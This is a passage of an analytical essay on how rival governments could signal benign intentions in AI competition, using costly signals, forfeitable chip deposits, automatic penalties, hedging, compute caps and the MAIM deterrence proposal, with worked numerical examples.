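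The main example is Gorbachev's domestic reforms. In 1986 he released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile. Between 1986 and 1988 the number of exit visas for Soviet Jews rose from 1,000 to 80,000. New laws allowed private enterprise, and glasnost, or openness, gave the press more freedom. Soviet leaders expected these reforms to reduce corruption and make the economy more efficient whatever the West did. Kydd considers the INF Treaty of December 1987 the first important costly signal of the period, but McManus and her coauthors argue that the reforms had already begun to build the trust that made the treaty possible, and they quote American officials who said so. The sequence fits their argument, but Gorbachev was also making concessions on missiles in those years, and a single case can't show that the treaty would have failed without the reforms.

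A unilateral first step never distinguished greedy states from benign ones in the earlier calculations, but it may do so if the step is worth taking anyway. A state in that position can go first even if it knows that its rival will not reciprocate at once. After the South Korean coup of 1961, the new military government suppressed communists and reformed the economy for its own reasons while the United States withheld recognition. By the end of the year, President Kennedy had received its leader at the White House.

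A government gains from pausing to repair a dangerous model whether or not anyone else stops, so the pause easily passes the test of independence, which removes the fear of exploitation. But a greedy government gains just as much from the repair as a benign one. Such pauses, including those of 2026, are therefore safe to take, but a rival learns almost nothing from them.

Long repairs may be an exception. A government that expected great gains from being first would be tempted to restart with the work half done, so waiting eight months for a thorough repair would be better evidence of a government's aims than waiting two weeks. But the rival would have to know how long the repair needed, which is hard to judge from outside.

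Limits on a government's own power may reveal more about its intentions. Patell and Guest suggest strengthening Congress's control over the use of force and over secret weapons programmes derived from AI. A benign administration could value such oversight for domestic reasons, while one that hoped to use a decisive advantage would resent it. The rules would need careful wording to cover an AI-enabled first strike, which might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. A 2014 bill on war powers covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week. Patell and Guest also warn that new rules for AI-derived weapons could alarm a rival, who might take them as a sign that such weapons were coming.

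### Deposits that a cheat would lose

A forfeitable deposit reduces what a greedy state gains by cheating. Suppose a state that joins the cap hands over assets worth 6, which it gets back only if it keeps its word. Cheating now brings a greedy state 8 − 3 − 6 = −1, so it is no longer worthwhile. An honest state gets its deposit back and in principle loses nothing.

In practice, inspectors sometimes report a false breach or miss a real one. If the chance of a false report is 5%, the deposit costs a benign state 0.3 on average and reduces its margin from 0.4 to 0.1, so the cap is still just worth joining. At 10%, the expected cost is 0.6 and the benign state declines. A deposit of 6 deters a greedy state only if it expects to be caught more than five times in six. If inspectors caught only half of all cheats, the deposit would have to be at least 10, and even a 5% chance of a false report would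 then cost the benign state too much.

The table shows how the answer changes with the speed of detection and the size of the prize. It assumes that losses and gains from cheating grow steadily until detection, that cheating is always detected eventually, and that trust is 40%.

| Change to the example | Trust a benign state needs | Smallest deposit that stops cheating | Highest tolerable rate of wrongful forfeiture |
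|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 5 | 8% |
| Detection after one month | 17% | None needed | Does not apply |
| Detection after six months | 55% | 13 | None, since the cap is already too risky |
| Prize of 20 instead of 8 | 37.5% | 17 | 2.4% |
| Prize of 80 instead of 8 | 37.5% | 77 | 0.5% |

Faster detection reduces the benign state's exposure and leaves a cheat too little time to recover the 3 it gave up to join. A larger prize for cheating requires a larger deposit, which a benign state can entrust only to inspectors who almost never make a mistake. The last two rows make the design look better than it should, because a larger prize for the cheat would probably also mean a larger loss for its victim.

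These figures describe a state that makes a deposit while its rival does not. Two states could do much better if both paid the deposit before either held back. A greedy rival that meant to cheat would then refuse to pay, and the benign state would lose nothing and remain free to act. Its expected gain would be 0.4 × (10 − 0.3) = 3.88 with a 5% error rate and 3.76 with a 10% rate. The order of the steps matters more here than making the inspectors modestly more accurate.

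A deposit can stop a state from cheating without revealing its aims. If taking part in the cap is worth more than 3 to a greedy state, it will pay the deposit and comply. This is the pooling outcome in Patell and Guest's models. The rival is safe for six months, which may be all it wanted, but it should not treat compliance under a deposit as evidence of what the state would do without one.

### Who could hold the deposit

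Patell and Guest see a problem with returning the deposit on a fixed date, because a greedy state could wait for its money and then attack. They prefer an asset that a state can leave with someone else indefinitely and still use, and AI chips are their leading candidate. The United States could house many of its chips in a country it had little control over, run them remotely, and lose them if it broke its word.

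Chips have another advantage over money if the promise is to respect a compute cap, because forfeiting them slows down a state that cheats. The earlier example's 72-day run on 200,000 chips would take 120 days if the state had lost 80,000 of them to a foreign host. Even with the money to replace them, the state would wait months or years for new chips. But the owner would be running its best models on foreign soil, where the host might try to steal them.

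The rival would be a poor custodian because it would have a motive to invent a breach and keep the chips, though requiring forfeited chips to be destroyed would weaken that motive. A small neutral country would have less reason to cheat but might give in to threats. Several hosts would be harder to intimidate, especially if any one of them could disable its share without asking the others.

All these arrangements are doubtful if one state gains a decisive strategic advantage. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro find that greater power makes a state's threats more credible and its assurances less so. A dominant state might also take its deposit back by force. Patell and Guest think the custodian could reduce this danger by destroying the assets as soon as it noticed an attack, so that an aggressor would have to strike its victim and the custodian at the same time. They also consider a deposit that grows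 with the economy, or one of things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as historic artefacts, though the threat of losing artefacts seems very unlikely to deter a government bent on world dominance.

The best hope is probably to make a state forfeit its deposit for an offence it would commit before becoming dominant, such as secretly exceeding a compute cap. At that point it has not yet gained its advantage, and other countries can still seize its chips. Nobody could enforce a promise about how it will behave once it is dominant. Patell and Guest propose instead holding the deposit for some years after AI reaches an agreed level, which would at least give weaker states time to negotiate or catch up.

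### Automatic penalties

If no custodian is strong enough, a machine or a legal rule might impose the penalty. Patell and Guest imagine a switch that cuts the power to important military data centres if sensors detect an American first strike. The shutdown could last for a fixed period or be lifted gradually. An enemy might forge the evidence that triggers the switch, and the United States might build new systems without one. They suggest that such construction could also trigger the switch, but admit that this would be technically very difficult.

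They also discuss "active shields", weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. Relying on them would take away a greedy state's ability to strike first, while a benign state would lose little. The shields would have to make up most of the arsenal, and their owner must not be able to set them off by faking an attack. A device that disables a missile when it crosses a border is simpler, since it needs to detect only its own location.

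The closest real precedent is a legal mechanism in UN Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Any party to the deal could report a serious breach, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Because sanctions returned by default, Iran's friends could not veto them, and any permanent member that wanted them back could veto the vote to keep them suspended.

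This "snapback" would suit an AI agreement, because neither the United States nor China could veto a penalty that took effect by default. But other countries would still have to carry out the penalty, and they could dispute whether the rule applied. When the United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, two years after it had left the deal, most of the Council denied that it still had the right. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025 and the sanctions formally returned a month later, but Russia and China refused to accept that they were valid.

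Patell and Guest are undecided about whether such a system should have an override. A dominant state might abuse it to escape punishment, but without one a false alarm could be disastrous. The affordability test suggests that the answer depends on the size of the penalty. A benign state can tolerate an 8% error rate with a penalty of 5 and might accept that without an override, but it would be unwise to accept a penalty of 77 on the same terms.

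### A rival that hedges

The receiver of a signal can also make it more informative. *Hedging for Better Bets* (Yoder 2019) models a declining state that opposes a rising one to a limited extent, so that the rising state gains less by pretending to be friendly. In the model, the rising state's cooperation then becomes strong enough evidence of benign aims to dissuade the declining state from preventive war, even during large shifts in power.

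Schram and Yoder, in *Putting Yourself Out There*, reach a similar conclusion with a model that gives the states more choices. The rising state decides how far to challenge the other state, which affects how much power it gains, and the other state can do nothing, harass it or go to war. In the model, the option to harass prevents war and lets a rising state show good faith by holding back. They present this as an answer to the common view that low-level conflict is destabilising.

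In the compute example, a state might hedge by keeping idle chips ready and continuing to train smaller models. Suppose this halves both the loss from being exploited and the gain from cheating, but reduces the value of mutual restraint from 10 to 7. At 40% trust, the cap is then worth 2.8 − 1.8 = 1 to a benign state, compared with 0.4 without the hedge. A greedy state would gain only 4 − 3 = 1 by cheating, so a deposit slightly above 1 would stop it. Above 50% trust, a benign state does better without the hedge, which gives up too much of the benefit of restraint.

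Hedging can look like greed. American controls on chip exports limit what China could gain from a false promise, but they also widen the American lead, and Beijing can't easily tell which purpose they serve. A hedge that only prepares a state to recover quickly should cause less suspicion. Announcing the hedge's limits in advance would also help, because the rival could then notice if it grew beyond them.

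### A pause, a cap and the destruction of chips

These designs help some forms of restraint more than others. At the same rates as the six-month cap, a benign state would gain about 0.8 from a two-week pause if both sides kept to it. It would lose about 0.9 if the rival cheated throughout, because the pause would end before anyone detected the breach. At 40% trust the pause fails the affordability test, though the expected loss is only about 0.25 and a state might accept that for the sake of better relations. The greater weakness is that a greedy state would give up very little in two weeks and could then win its 8 under a later, larger agreement. A deposit would stop it only if the custodian kept the deposit until the larger agreement had also ended.

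A verified six-month cap is more promising because it lasts long enough for inspectors to find a breach, and a right to resume after a breach would limit the damage. On its own, the cap would probably be too small to deter a greedy state. With Yoder and Haynes's payoffs and trust at 40%, such a state would copy any first step with less than 80% of the stakes of the main decision, and a six-month cap is only half as long as a year-long halt. Deposits that both sides pay in advance could make up the difference. The design also depends on verification that is still partly at the research stage. If inspectors needed four months instead of three, a benign state at 40% trust would not join without those deposits or a hedge.

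Destroying chips is more persuasive and much more dangerous. Suppose each side agrees to scrap half its stock and values the longer restraint that follows at 15. If the rival secretly keeps its chips, the honest state loses 2 a month for the 15 months it needs to replace its own, or 30 in all. It would therefore need to be at least 67% confident that the rival will comply. A greedy state that actually gave up its chips might lose 12, more than the 8 it could gain, so it would refuse. Two states could reduce the possible loss to 3 by destroying their chips in ten matched batches and stopping if either fell behind, but a greedy state posing as an honest one could also stop after one batch. Sending the chips to a third country would impose much of the same loss on a cheat while letting an honest state keep using them.

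### The case for deterrence

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a scheme meant to work without trust. They expect great powers to sabotage any foreign AI project that threatens their survival, and TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* argues that this threat may deter states from seeking supremacy. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists the likely means as cyberattacks on data centres and physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure.

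In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the scheme against its critics. Patell and Guest quote their claim that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them", where ASI means artificial superintelligence, and object that it ignores the possibility of building trust deliberately. At very low trust, Hendrycks and Khoja have the stronger argument. At 10% trust, the cap in the example would bring a benign state an expected gain of 1 and an expected loss of 5.4. A threat of sabotage requires no trust, no custodian and no agreement from the target.

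Yet deterrence, like a deposit, depends on a state knowing what its rival is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes this its main objection. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) compares the scheme with an earlier proposal to bomb rogue data centres, which assumed that states could recognise dangerous progress and interrupt it in time. If a cheating state would lose 6 from sabotage, it would have to expect detection five times in six to be deterred, as with the deposit. If it would lose 20, detection a quarter of the time would be enough, but a 5% chance of a mistaken attack would then mean an average loss of 1 for a benign state, before counting the risk that it hit back. Better monitoring makes the threat more reliable and the cap less risky to try. If cheating were detected after one month, a benign state would need only 17% trust.

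Deterrence also needs some reassurance. Yoder repeats Thomas Schelling's point that a threat to shoot someone unless he stops includes a promise not to shoot if he does. A government that expected sabotage however carefully it behaved would have no reason to hold back, and might hide its data centres and speed up its AI work. Reassurance in turn depends on some ability to punish. Yoder argues that a state tries to reassure a rival only if the rival could otherwise protect itself in ways that hurt the state. A country that tried to look harmless by giving up every means of interfering with its rival's AI projects would also remove one of the rival's main reasons to prove its own good intentions.
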